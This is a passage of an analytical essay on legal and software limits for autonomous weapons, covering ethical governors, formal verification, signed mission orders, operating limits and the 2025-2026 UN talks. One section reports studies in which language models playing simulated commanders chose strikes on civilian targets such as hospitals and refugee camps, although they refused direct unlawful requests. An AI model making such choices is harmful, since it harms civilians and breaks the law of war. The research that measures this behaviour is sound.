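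In the first mission, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor recorded that the target was discriminated, was inside the kill zone and was near a cultural landmark. That made the formula for cultural property true, so the governor blocked the attack.

The law quoted in that record forbids attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings and historic monuments. The formula also protects enemy soldiers who happen to be standing near such a place, although they are generally lawful targets. This makes it a conservative rule, whether or not the programmers meant it to forbid more than the law does. A different programmer could have written a formula that forbids less than the law.

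In the second mission, an enemy convoy had a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. Attacking the convoy broke no prohibition, and the order to engage enemy convoys required it. The search began with the GBU-12 bomb, which had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a convoy of two to four vehicles, according to the prototype's invented figures. The governor rejected release points from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It then found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Because level 2 permits low collateral damage, the governor allowed the aircraft to drop the bomb.

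The convoy's closeness to the hospital did not prevent the attack, because the prototype's rule on hospitals forbids only damaging them. Its rule on landmarks is stricter and forbids attacks near them. Soldiers beside a landmark such as a gravestone were therefore safer than soldiers beside a hospital, which is hard to defend legally or ethically. This kind of inconsistency arises when people write rules one at a time.

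The order in which the governor searches for a weapon affects the risk to the people in the taxi. In the same invented figures, the bomb could harm civilians within 2,000 feet, but a Hellfire only within 20 feet. Each Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. If the four missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. A commander might reasonably choose the bomb anyway, but the governor never compares the two options, because it tries a less effective weapon only after a more effective one has failed the tests. A more cautious search would start with the least harmful weapon and move to a more harmful one only if the first was not good enough. This would be closer to the legal duty to choose weapons that spare civilians.

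The algorithm searches over weapons and positions but not times, so it has no step for evaluating a delay. If the convoy was about to drive on and leave the taxi behind, waiting two minutes might have spared everyone in the taxi.

### What the demonstrations took for granted

The research assumes that a machine can accurately tell targets apart in the confusion of war, which Arkin's team called a major assumption. The simulations did not test this. The computer scientists Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that each scenario supplied the necessary information up front. The simulated aircraft recognised a cemetery because the programmers had entered the cemetery's location. The two missions show that the governor's logic works when its information is correct.

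Obligations and prohibitions both take effect only if the evidence for them is there, so missing information prevents an attack under an obligation but permits one under a prohibition. If the map leaves out the cemetery, the governor never records "near a cultural landmark", the prohibition's formula is false, and the governor treats the funeral as a legitimate target. US records listed the school in Minab as a Revolutionary Guards facility, so a governor relying on them would have had no statement about a school.

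Programmers can rewrite a prohibition as a requirement, so that a missing or outdated map prevents an attack instead of allowing it. In place of "do not attack if a school is near", they can write "attack only if a map less than a month old shows no school within 500 metres". The army would then miss engagements wherever its maps are poor, which in wartime could be most places.

Arkin and colleagues want the robot to obey the laws of war strictly, whatever the consequences. But they would let a human commander override a constraint in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", after the system has warned him and he has accepted responsibility. They also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. They note that soldiers have often died needlessly or broken the law because somebody worded the rules badly or failed to explain them.

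The ethical parts of the design exclude machine learning, except for changes to explicit constraints that an operator can inspect before a mission. People can read the governor's rules one by one, but they can't read a neural network that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures. Most recognition software now works this way, and the governor's rules depend on its output.

### A filter that can only refuse

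Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, have proposed a "minimally just" AI that only recognises protected people and objects, such as surrendering soldiers or a building marked with a red cross, and refuses to attack them. People remain responsible for every other judgement about the target. Scholz and Galliott contrast this with a "maximally just" machine, which would decide for itself whether an attack is right.

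Because its task is smaller, the filter avoids several of the governor's difficulties. It doesn't have to identify combatants, weigh military advantage or know what the commander has ordered. It can also be added to a weapon that is not autonomous, such as a missile flying to coordinates that a person chose. If the filter misses a red cross, the missile does what it would have done anyway, while a false detection means the army loses an attack. The filter can therefore only reduce the number of wrongful engagements, as long as people use the weapon as they did before.

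People may use a weapon differently once it has a filter, though. Suppose the filter stops 80 per cent of wrongful attacks on hospitals, but commanders who trust it fire six times as often in districts with hospitals. Wrongful attacks on hospitals would then rise by a fifth.

Most civilians also carry no sign that they are protected. The girls cutting grass in Kunar wore no emblem, and Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul had none. To protect them, the filter would have to recognise civilians in general, the hard problem it was meant to avoid. An enemy can also exploit the filter by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries. This is unlawful, and a human analyst might recognise the deception, but a missile programmed not to attack anything marked with a red cross would spare the lorries.

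### What a proof covers

Testing can show that a governor obeyed its rules in the cases tested. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program has a given property in every case covered by a model of the program. In one method, model checking, a computer explores every state the program can reach and reports any in which the property fails.

Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues applied model checking to ETHAN, a system designed for uncrewed aircraft in exceptional situations where normal procedures no longer suffice. A planner gives ETHAN several plans, each labelled with the principles it would violate, for example by breaking the rules of the air or ending in a collision. An ethical policy ranks these violations. According to Dennis and Fisher, the team verified that ETHAN follows this policy, so that it selects a plan that violates a principle only if all the other available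 plans are worse.

ETHAN has to choose something, because an aircraft in trouble has to come down. The property to prove for the governor would be easier to state, because the governor can always decline to fire. If its rules depended on 20 statements that can each be true or false, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. A computer could check them all and prove that the governor never allows an attack when the statement "near a hospital" is true. By contrast, three thousand trials without a mistake would show only that such errors are probably rarer than one in a thousand.

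However, this proof does not establish that the statement will be present whenever there is a hospital. If the perception software misses 2 per cent of hospitals, the statement will be absent in 20 of 1,000 approaches to hospitals, and the governor may permit all 20 attacks without contradicting the proof. Dennis and Fisher propose an architecture in which specialised modules gather evidence about separate concerns, such as safety or privacy, and an "arbiter" applies the rules to that evidence. Engineers can verify the arbiter by itself, but they need other methods to find out whether the evidence is accurate.

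Dennis and Fisher also distinguish between implementing a rule incorrectly and stating a rule that does not reflect people's values. Model checking can catch the first error but not the second. A proof that the governor applies its necessity table correctly would still be valid if someone had swapped two of the columns by mistake. Such mistakes become more likely as the number of rules grows. In one system they survey, a care robot with only six possible actions needed a principle that divides the possible comparisons between actions into 13 regions.

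A proof about a model applies to the finished weapon only if the program on the drone's processor behaves like the model that the computer checked, and any software update could change that. Verification is still useful, because an army that has proved its governor obeys the rules can look for the remaining errors in the sensors, the maps and the rules themselves.

### Signed orders, checked at run time

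A proof doesn't show that the rules loaded into a weapon are the ones its commander approved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a general scheme for tying AI systems to the people who answer for them. In the chapter on defence, an army would write its rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan as clauses. Each clause in a mission plan pairs a paragraph of the ordinary order with a rule that a computer can apply. The officer who approves the plan signs it cryptographically, which records who approved it and makes later tampering detectable.

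A component called the "legal interlock" compares each proposed action with the clauses before the machine acts, then allows the action, denies it or refers it to a named commander. On a physical system such as a drone, a dedicated chip would do the checking, so the interlock would also work when the radio link is down.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional exercise in which an uncrewed aircraft searches for people in alpine terrain, where it is likely to lose contact. The mission plan has six clauses. Four go onto the chip before launch, and the chip blocks any manoeuvre outside them. When the link returns, the aircraft sends back a record of each decision, and computers at base check the record against the other two clauses. An order withdrawing the mission's authority also cannot reach the aircraft until the link returns. Until the order arrives, the aircraft's authority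 ends only at the limits set in the plan.

Several features of AULA address weaknesses of conservative rules. The 500-metre limit on a munition depends on controlling who can change it to 200, and a signed clause would at least leave a record of the change. If somebody retrains the recognition software after the legal review, it no longer matches the registered version, which can trigger the withdrawal of its authority. For selected types of attack, several officers' separate interlocks would all have to allow the attack, so a hacker who took over one could not authorise force. After an attack that killed civilians, investigators could find out who had approved it, under which orders and on what data. Such a record would help most investigations of drone strikes, even if no software had made a decision.

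AULA is a design that nobody has shown to work in a weapon. The exercise concerns a rescue aircraft, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They also list empirical validation as an open question.

The interlock's check on data is also limited, because a signature shows where a record came from but not whether it is true. The check can reject intelligence that somebody has altered or whose origin it cannot confirm. But the American record of the Minab school could have passed, because it was a genuine entry in the right database, even though it was years out of date.

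### Measuring what nobody can prove

An army has to rely on tests when software is too complicated to verify. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. In December 2024 it announced seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. Much like the results of the trials discussed earlier, a good score on these benchmarks would be evidence about the weapon's behaviour in the situations they include, but it would not constrain the weapon as a governor does.

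Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can interpret a plain-English order such as "do not fire near the border" without being given a distance in metres, which makes them attractive for building prohibitions into weapons. They are also the most prominent example of software that nobody can fully verify, because nobody can list all the states of a large language model and check each one, the way Dennis and Fisher's group did with ETHAN. Whether such models respect IHL has to be tested by experiment, and the experiments published so far test them as advisers or simulated commanders, not inside weapons.

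The most reassuring result is that models usually refuse when asked directly to help break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of IHL, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent. Some refusals were curt, while others explained which rule the request would break. Arkin and colleagues thought a robot should refuse unlawful orders, and these models mostly refused requests that were obviously unlawful.

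Models do worse when they have to choose the targets themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six fictional nations over 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per nation per turn from a list of 30. The list included 15 strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as power stations and bridges, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

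| Model | Runs with at least one civilian target struck | Average strikes on civilian targets per run | Average strikes on dual-use targets per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The choices also became more harmful as the war went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks, and the average figure per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

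Six nations each choosing three actions per turn over 14 turns make up to 252 choices in a run. A program that picked at random would have struck civilian targets about 42 times, so even LLaMA 3.1 mostly avoided them. But ordering even one strike on a refugee camp is still a war crime. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have made the models more aggressive. The study also had no human players, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better in the same game.

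GPT-4o, which was tested in both experiments, refused nearly every request to help break the law but struck a civilian target in about a third of its simulated wars. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that refusing an obviously unlawful request is poor evidence of how a model will choose among options when its goal is to win.

The list correctly labelled each target, so recognition was not the difficulty, but all three models still chose some of the civilian ones. The ethical governor has the opposite weakness, because it enforces its rules reliably but the weapon may not recognise what a target is. A fixed prohibition on the five civilian targets, placed between the model and the simulated weapons, would have blocked all of those strikes. It would not have stopped the far more numerous strikes on dual-use targets, whose lawfulness depends on how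 the enemy is using the bridge or power station and how many civilians would suffer.

Newer tests use larger sets of legal questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) has 519 prompts based on American military doctrine on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics, and measures how often models answer correctly and how often they refuse. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests models on 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for legal compliance, at 92.0 per cent, and refused 8.1 per cent of the queries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly more, at 10.3 per cent, but scored lower on those it answered, at 85.0 per cent. An army therefore cannot use a model's refusal rate to judge how lawful its other answers are.

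Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a portable device, had the lowest score, 31.0 per cent. That score matters most for weapons because a drone that has to work without a radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre and would have to carry a small one. *WARBENCH* found fundamental violations of the law among the small models. The strongest models made subtler mistakes, sometimes misjudging proportionality when an attack had several competing objectives. A governor can catch a small model's strike on a hospital if the sensors recognise the hospital. For proportionality it relies only on its table, and someone still has to decide which number to assign to the target.

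## Limits on targets, area and time

Before an autonomous weapon is activated, operating limits fix what types of target it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits let an army use what it knows about an area to leave the weapon with fewer and easier judgements. For example, a drone that sometimes confuses tractors with tanks would be dangerous in a farming district, but it may do no harm in a valley that the commander knows holds only enemy tanks and empty fields.

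Firing thresholds and software prohibitions make a weapon more careful about each object it examines, whereas operating limits reduce the number of objects. If a weapon examines *N* civilian objects and has a probability *e* of mistaking each one for a target, the average number of mistakes is

*N* × *e*.

Raising the threshold lowers *e*, while a smaller area or a shorter flight lowers *N*. Suppose a drone with several small bombs searches 50 square kilometres of farmland an hour, with one tractor per square kilometre, and mistakes one tractor in 100 for a tank. In an hour it examines 50 tractors and makes 0.5 mistakes on average. If it instead makes one pass over 10 square kilometres, it examines 10 tractors and makes 0.1 mistakes on average.

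That fivefold improvement may be worth very little. If five tanks are spread evenly over the 50 square kilometres, the box contains only one of them. The army then gives up lawful attacks in the same proportion as it avoids mistakes, which it could also have done by flying the drone less often. But if scouts have watched four of the five tanks drive into a wood, and the commander draws the box around that wood, the drone keeps most of its targets and still meets only a fifth of the tractors. The benefit of limiting the area therefore depends on how well the commander knows where the enemy and the civilians are.

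### What the weapon may attack

Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object can become a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use. A school with troops in it, for example, is a military objective by use. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A tank remains a military objective between launch and impact, but an object targeted for its use may not. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes.

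This limit would restrict some armies far more than others. A country facing an armoured invasion would lose few of the attacks it most wants to make, but a government fighting rebels who travel in pickup trucks and sleep in farmhouses could use the weapon against almost nothing. Even with the limit, the weapon could still mistake a tractor for a tank, attack a crew that is trying to surrender, or hit a tank parked in a market. Since 2021 the ICRC has also wanted to confine the weapons to situations without civilians, which would protect the people in the market but not the surrendering crew.

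The ICRC would ban all autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces might use such weapons if armies develop them, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them. The proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. A munition that recognises tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew.

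Even in an evacuated border strip, where almost anyone who walks in is a soldier, the weapon would need to recognise deserters and soldiers who want to surrender, because they would have to cross the same strip. The ICRC's argument is strong for the weapons that armies have now. But it is a prediction about risk, so better recognition of surrender could weaken it without affecting the dignity objection.

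### Where it may search, and for how long

An area limit keeps a weapon away from people the commander has not considered. Software that is right nearly every time on a front line can be wrong half the time in a district full of civilians, so straying a few kilometres can matter more than a large difference in accuracy. However, an enemy who learns the limits can stay outside them, and the weapon cannot attack even a column of tanks once it has left the permitted area.

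To obey a limit on area, a weapon must also be able to determine its position. When jamming cuts off satellite navigation, a drone may have to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows with distance. If the error is 2 per cent of the distance flown, the drone could be off by a kilometre after 50 kilometres. To ensure that it stayed inside a box 5 kilometres square, it would then have to keep its estimated position at least a kilometre from every edge, which leaves a 3-kilometre square, or 36 per cent of the area.

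Limits on how long a weapon may operate address the risk that information about its targets will go out of date. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the experts' last session, Ireland's delegate explained that the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. If a tenth of the remaining lawful targets on a list stop being lawful each hour, because troops leave or families return, 90 per cent of the list is still valid after one hour but only 53 per cent (0.9⁶) after six.

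Ireland was worried about a gap in the Geneva characterisation, which excludes weapons whose operator has chosen a specific target or group of targets. The talks' chair recorded in the United Nations transcript of 4 September that a group of targets means one the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If an officer picks out a tank formation and launches a munition that takes an hour to arrive, the tanks may have left by then and a queue of refugees may have taken their place on the road. The weapon would still fall outside the text because a person chose the target, so any limit the text set on duration would not apply to it. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, which would close most of the gap.

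The starting point of a time limit matters as much as its length. A munition with a 30-minute limit, launched at three o'clock based on a photograph taken at noon, can attack on information that is three and a half hours old. A limit on the age of the intelligence might have saved the school in Minab, where the records were years out of date. A limit on flight time would not have, because a missile flies for a few hours at most.

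A short time limit restricts endurance, one of the main attractions of an autonomous weapon. Munitions meant to wait above a crossroads until a convoy arrives will lose most of their value if they have to leave after 20 minutes.

### A precedent in numbers

States have already put a numerical time limit on a weapon that attacks without a person approving each attack. Amended Protocol II, which they adopted in 1996 under the convention that hosts the Geneva talks, regulates landmines. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines by artillery or aircraft, at least 90 per cent of the activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, such as a battery that runs down. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 able to function after 120 days.

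Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may survive the first month, and at most 10 may still work after four months. Troops who lay anti-personnel mines by hand do not need these mechanisms if they put the mines inside a marked, fenced and monitored area. The negotiators in effect let an army choose between a limit on time and a limit on area.

A similar rule for loitering munitions might require that no more than one in 1,000 can still attack an hour after launch. Engineers could test this far more easily than whether the munition recognises civilians. By the rule of three, about 3,000 trials without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the munition meets the limit. The trials would not need to recreate villages or the people in them, because a timer works in much the same way anywhere. Cold and rough handling affect the timer, but testers can reproduce both.

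Limiting a mine's life to 30 days does not stop it from killing civilians as well as soldiers during that time. States could also postpone the self-destruction requirements for up to nine years. Many governments thought the rules were too weak, and in 1997 a group of states agreed in Ottawa, outside the convention, to ban anti-personnel mines completely. The United States and Russia accepted the numerical limits but did not join the ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because of the threat from Russia. A moderate limit may keep more armies following the rules during a crisis, although five withdrawals from a treaty with more than 160 members are weak evidence for that.

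### Counting attacks and calling them off

A limit on the number of attacks restricts how often a weapon can repeat a mistake. If snow makes the software mistake parked buses for missile launchers, a drone with ten bombs may destroy ten buses unless it has to stop after the first. The limit works by giving a person time to notice the error, so an army that sends out ten drones limited to one attack each in the same snow will lose the benefit unless someone examines the first result before launching the rest. The limit hinders an army most when many targets appear at once and the radio link is down, which is the kind of battle for which armies want these weapons.

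Limits on single weapons fail to restrain a swarm, because a hundred drones limited to one attack each can still make a hundred attacks. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS avoids this problem by referring to the scale of the whole operation, including target types, duration, area and number of attacks.

The ability to deactivate a weapon helps when circumstances change after launch, such as when a ceasefire is agreed or a bus stops beside the target. It requires someone to be watching and a communications link, which an enemy can jam or imitate. The December draft would have states ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" fit it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it. A munition with a timer and no radio would satisfy that wording, although nobody could deactivate it remotely for a ceasefire. Whether deactivating a weapon is safe depends on who is relying on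 it at that moment.

All these limits are useless if the weapon can change them. A system that keeps learning in flight might come to associate fuel lorries with tanks and start to treat lorries as targets. Under the draft, states would therefore ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its mission parameters without a human, including through machine learning during the mission. This makes the weapon less flexible. A drone might, for instance, have to let a column go because it has moved 100 metres outside the permitted area. The word "significantly" may allow the drone to follow the column that far, but a programmer would have to decide what counts as significant. The provision also covers only changes made by the weapon, so a commander can still double the size of the area in the middle of a battle.

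### What the Geneva texts kept

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the expert group had already concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. By December 2025 the group's draft covered every limit described above, and one provision would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC reads that term as military objectives by nature, but the draft doesn't define it, and a less cautious government could argue that it includes a house occupied by soldiers. All the limits were also advisory, because the draft said only that states "should" follow them.

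The July 2026 draft report no longer restricted targets to military objects, but it kept other limits. In a statement to the experts on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch praised paragraph 36 for its restrictions on scale, target type, time, space and number of attacks, and urged states to keep them.

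The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after a last round of changes. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. It says the adopted version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or any international law other than IHL. The text also no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

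It is less clear how many of the operating limits survived. The chair said the result specified how people exercise control and included relevant measures, and Italy's delegate also spoke of concrete measures. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of some practical guidance on human control, and France's delegate listed limits on changes to mission parameters among the missing elements. Yet hours before the adoption, Türkiye had said it understood paragraph 36(d) to still allow a weapon to act on its own within mission parameters that a human had authorised. Either delegates removed a provision on mission parameters that evening, or they kept one that France considered inadequate.

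| Provision | ICRC proposal, August 2026 | Expert group's draft, December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Ban | Ban on use | Ban apparently kept |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No ban | No ban |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Required | "Military objects", undefined | Already gone from the July draft |
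| Limits on area, duration and number of attacks | Keep as in the July draft | Recommended | Unclear |
| No change of mission parameters by the weapon | Keep as in the July draft | Recommended | Accounts conflict |
| Predictable and reliable functioning | Required | Not mentioned | Removed |

The December draft also lacked the references to predictability and reliability. They were in the July draft, so delegates cut something fairly recent. The ICRC regarded them as paired with the ban on using weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit. That ban concerns the results of an attack, so a commander could satisfy it with an erratic weapon by releasing it over an empty desert, where the effects are limited whatever the weapon does. But this works only if the weapon stays over the desert, which depends on parts of the same weapon, such as its timer, navigation and off switch.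 Without a reliability requirement, the text requires limits but not proof that they hold.

### The November compromise

After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or 55 per cent. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 parties in August. However, the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block negotiations even when a majority supports them.

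Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The Seventh Review Conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026, agreed to less than this. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews reports that a binding protocol remains possible, and that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

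This was still a small advance, because the group's mandate is now to produce an instrument rather than only "elements of an instrument". But the hardest question, whether the instrument will be binding, remains open until at least 2028 under the same consensus rule, and the conference created no new restriction on any weapon.

Supporters of a treaty want it soon because armies are already adopting autonomous weapons. Austria's delegate argued that states need legal clarity and that many different national interpretations would undermine the law. Bangladesh's delegate said his country sees arms control as a calculation of security and rarely an act of goodwill. He warned that if states delay, military developments may make the points they now agree on obsolete. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments.

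Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It says that existing law is sufficient, that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Arkin made a similar claim about reducing harm, but his support was conditional on evidence, and Russia's statement included none.

In September the American delegation asked for more time rather than rejecting a treaty outright. It wanted several years of meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It argued that the group had run out of time to agree on these topics and that an instrument would need more detailed legal and technical work. It also wanted the group to keep up with rapid changes in technology and state practice.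 By November, according to RTS, the United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement. The American point about changing technology is a good argument against precise technical definitions, but a much weaker one against limits on area and time, which apply to a munition in the same way whatever software it runs.

The dispute is also about whether a rule should add to existing law or only restate it. A government that will accept only a restatement has to refuse any conservative rule. Türkiye stated for the record that every "must" in the September text reflects existing obligations and that the text creates no new ones. On that reading, the text contains no conservative rule. The ICRC wants its two additions so that a future treaty does more than repeat IHL.

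Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as states did with the Ottawa treaty on landmines. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations at the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. South Africa, India and South Korea have warned against splitting the work between forums, and a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the armies most likely to use the weapons. It would still bind the states that joined, and it might make it harder for others to buy or sell weapons without limits.

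### Limits in American policy

The United States resists binding international limits, but its own policy has included a version of them for years. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must be able to complete its attacks within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

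The directive combines an operating limit with a fallback. If a munition has not found its target when its 20 minutes run out, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the radio link, it can only end the engagement. The directive contains no figures, whereas Amended Protocol II sets a maximum that no officer can raise. Under the directive, a commander who intends a six-hour search over 500 square kilometres complies as fully as one who intends ten minutes over a single wood, provided the weapon stays within the plan.

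Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the design can keep to its limits and that realistic tests support this. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review, though not the separate legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". Under a waiver, a weapon must still keep to its time and area limits, but the senior officials no longer check the evidence that it can. The military is also most likely to have skipped some of the tests when it is in a hurry.

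In June 2026 a presidential order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That period ran out by the end of September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version or what it would change. Changing even a few words, for example to let a weapon continue searching after it lost contact or to let a less senior official grant waivers, could loosen the limits on every autonomous weapon the American military fields, and no treaty would prevent it.

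The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 guides the staffs who plan attacks and choose the area, target types and time, while the directive governs how engineers design a weapon and who approves it. The AI systems envisaged in the doctrine initiate actions while people monitor them. If one of these systems also proposed the limits for a mission, the officer approving them might have no more information about the area than the software had. In that case, the area limit would protect civilians only where the software's information was already right.

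## Why rules fail in circumstances nobody foresaw

Limits on targets, area and time reduce the number of unforeseen situations a weapon encounters, but some remain. A commander may restrict a weapon to a wood that holds four tanks, and an hour later villagers may take shelter there. The weapon will still fire or hold fire according to its rules, even if the people who wrote them never considered that possibility.

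### Clear cases and unclear ones

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes (reprinted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*). He answered that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by debatable cases. He later called this feature of rules "open texture", meaning that rules work smoothly in most ordinary cases, but at some point it becomes uncertain whether they apply.

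More careful drafting reduces the uncertainty but does not end it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gives two reasons: people who write rules cannot know every combination of facts the future will bring, and they have not decided what they want in cases they have not pictured. Whoever wrote the rule against vehicles in the park preferred quiet to cars, but had not decided whether quiet mattered more than letting a child drive an electric toy car. Definitions help only up to a point, because they also consist of general words.

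A park keeper deciding whether a ban on vehicles covers a toy car can consider what the ban is for. A munition's programmer has to decide beforehand, in terms that a sensor can measure. Take a rule against attacking medical vehicles. A white ambulance with a red cross is a clear case, but a farm lorry carrying wounded people on mattresses is not. If the programmer defines a medical vehicle as one that displays a red cross or red crescent, the software can classify every vehicle, but it will leave the farm lorry unprotected. Hart called this way of treating rules formalism. He thought it achieved certainty by settling questions in advance, "but also in the dark".

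Hart thought that fixed rules suit some kinds of conduct, and his simplest example was killing. The law can forbid it because few circumstances change how people regard it and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. War removes much of this simplicity, because killing enemy soldiers is lawful and the exceptions are much harder to describe. A conservative rule restores some of it by forbidding a weapon to fire unless a short list of conditions holds.

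### Four ways for a rule to fail

Rules for weapons can fail because no rule covers the case, because following a rule would defeat its purpose, because two rules conflict, or because the weapon applies a sound rule to incorrect information. Conservative design helps with some of these failures but makes others more common.

A programmer can leave out a case that the law covers. Article 42 of Additional Protocol I protects a pilot who parachutes from a stricken aircraft, but not paratroopers. Suppose a programmer forbids attacks on surrendering and wounded soldiers but forgets about pilots who bail out. A weapon that is allowed to attack any enemy soldier not covered by a prohibition could then shoot the pilot on his way down. A weapon that is allowed to attack only the types of target on a written list, as Arkin's governor requires, would hold fire. Holding fire by default works well when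 the rules omit a case, provided the software correctly classifies the target as not on the list. Software trained to recognise paratroopers may well mistake the pilot for one.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic example of a rule that defeats its purpose. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller asked what would happen if a group of patriots wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial in the park where Hart's rule bans vehicles. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies, even in an apparently clear case, without knowing what the rule is for.

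War produces real cases like Fuller's example. In August 2022 Ukraine lined Kyiv's main street with wrecked Russian tanks, and crowds of families came to look at them. A munition searching for the silhouette of a Russian tank would have matched the wrecks while children were climbing on them. A prohibition on firing near civilians would have protected the families if the munition's sensors had detected them. But prohibitions can also defeat their own purpose. A rule against attacking within 500 metres of a school is meant to protect children, and it would also stop the munition from attacking a rocket launcher that is parked beside an empty school and firing at an occupied one in the next town. Each added prohibition makes this kind of failure more common.

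Two prohibitions on attacking never conflict, because a weapon can obey both by holding fire. Conflicts begin when a rule requires it to do something. Suppose a munition must never come down outside its search area or within 500 metres of civilians, and refugees have filled the area since launch. When its battery runs out, it has to break one rule or the other. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) states that there is no clear method for handling conflicts of norms in AI, apart from randomness or arbitrary choice. Engineers can rank the rules, as the designers of ETHAN did, and a ranking always produces an answer. But somebody has to choose the ranking before knowing how much harm each violation will do. If the search area ranks first, the munition will come down among the refugees even when an empty field lies just outside the boundary.

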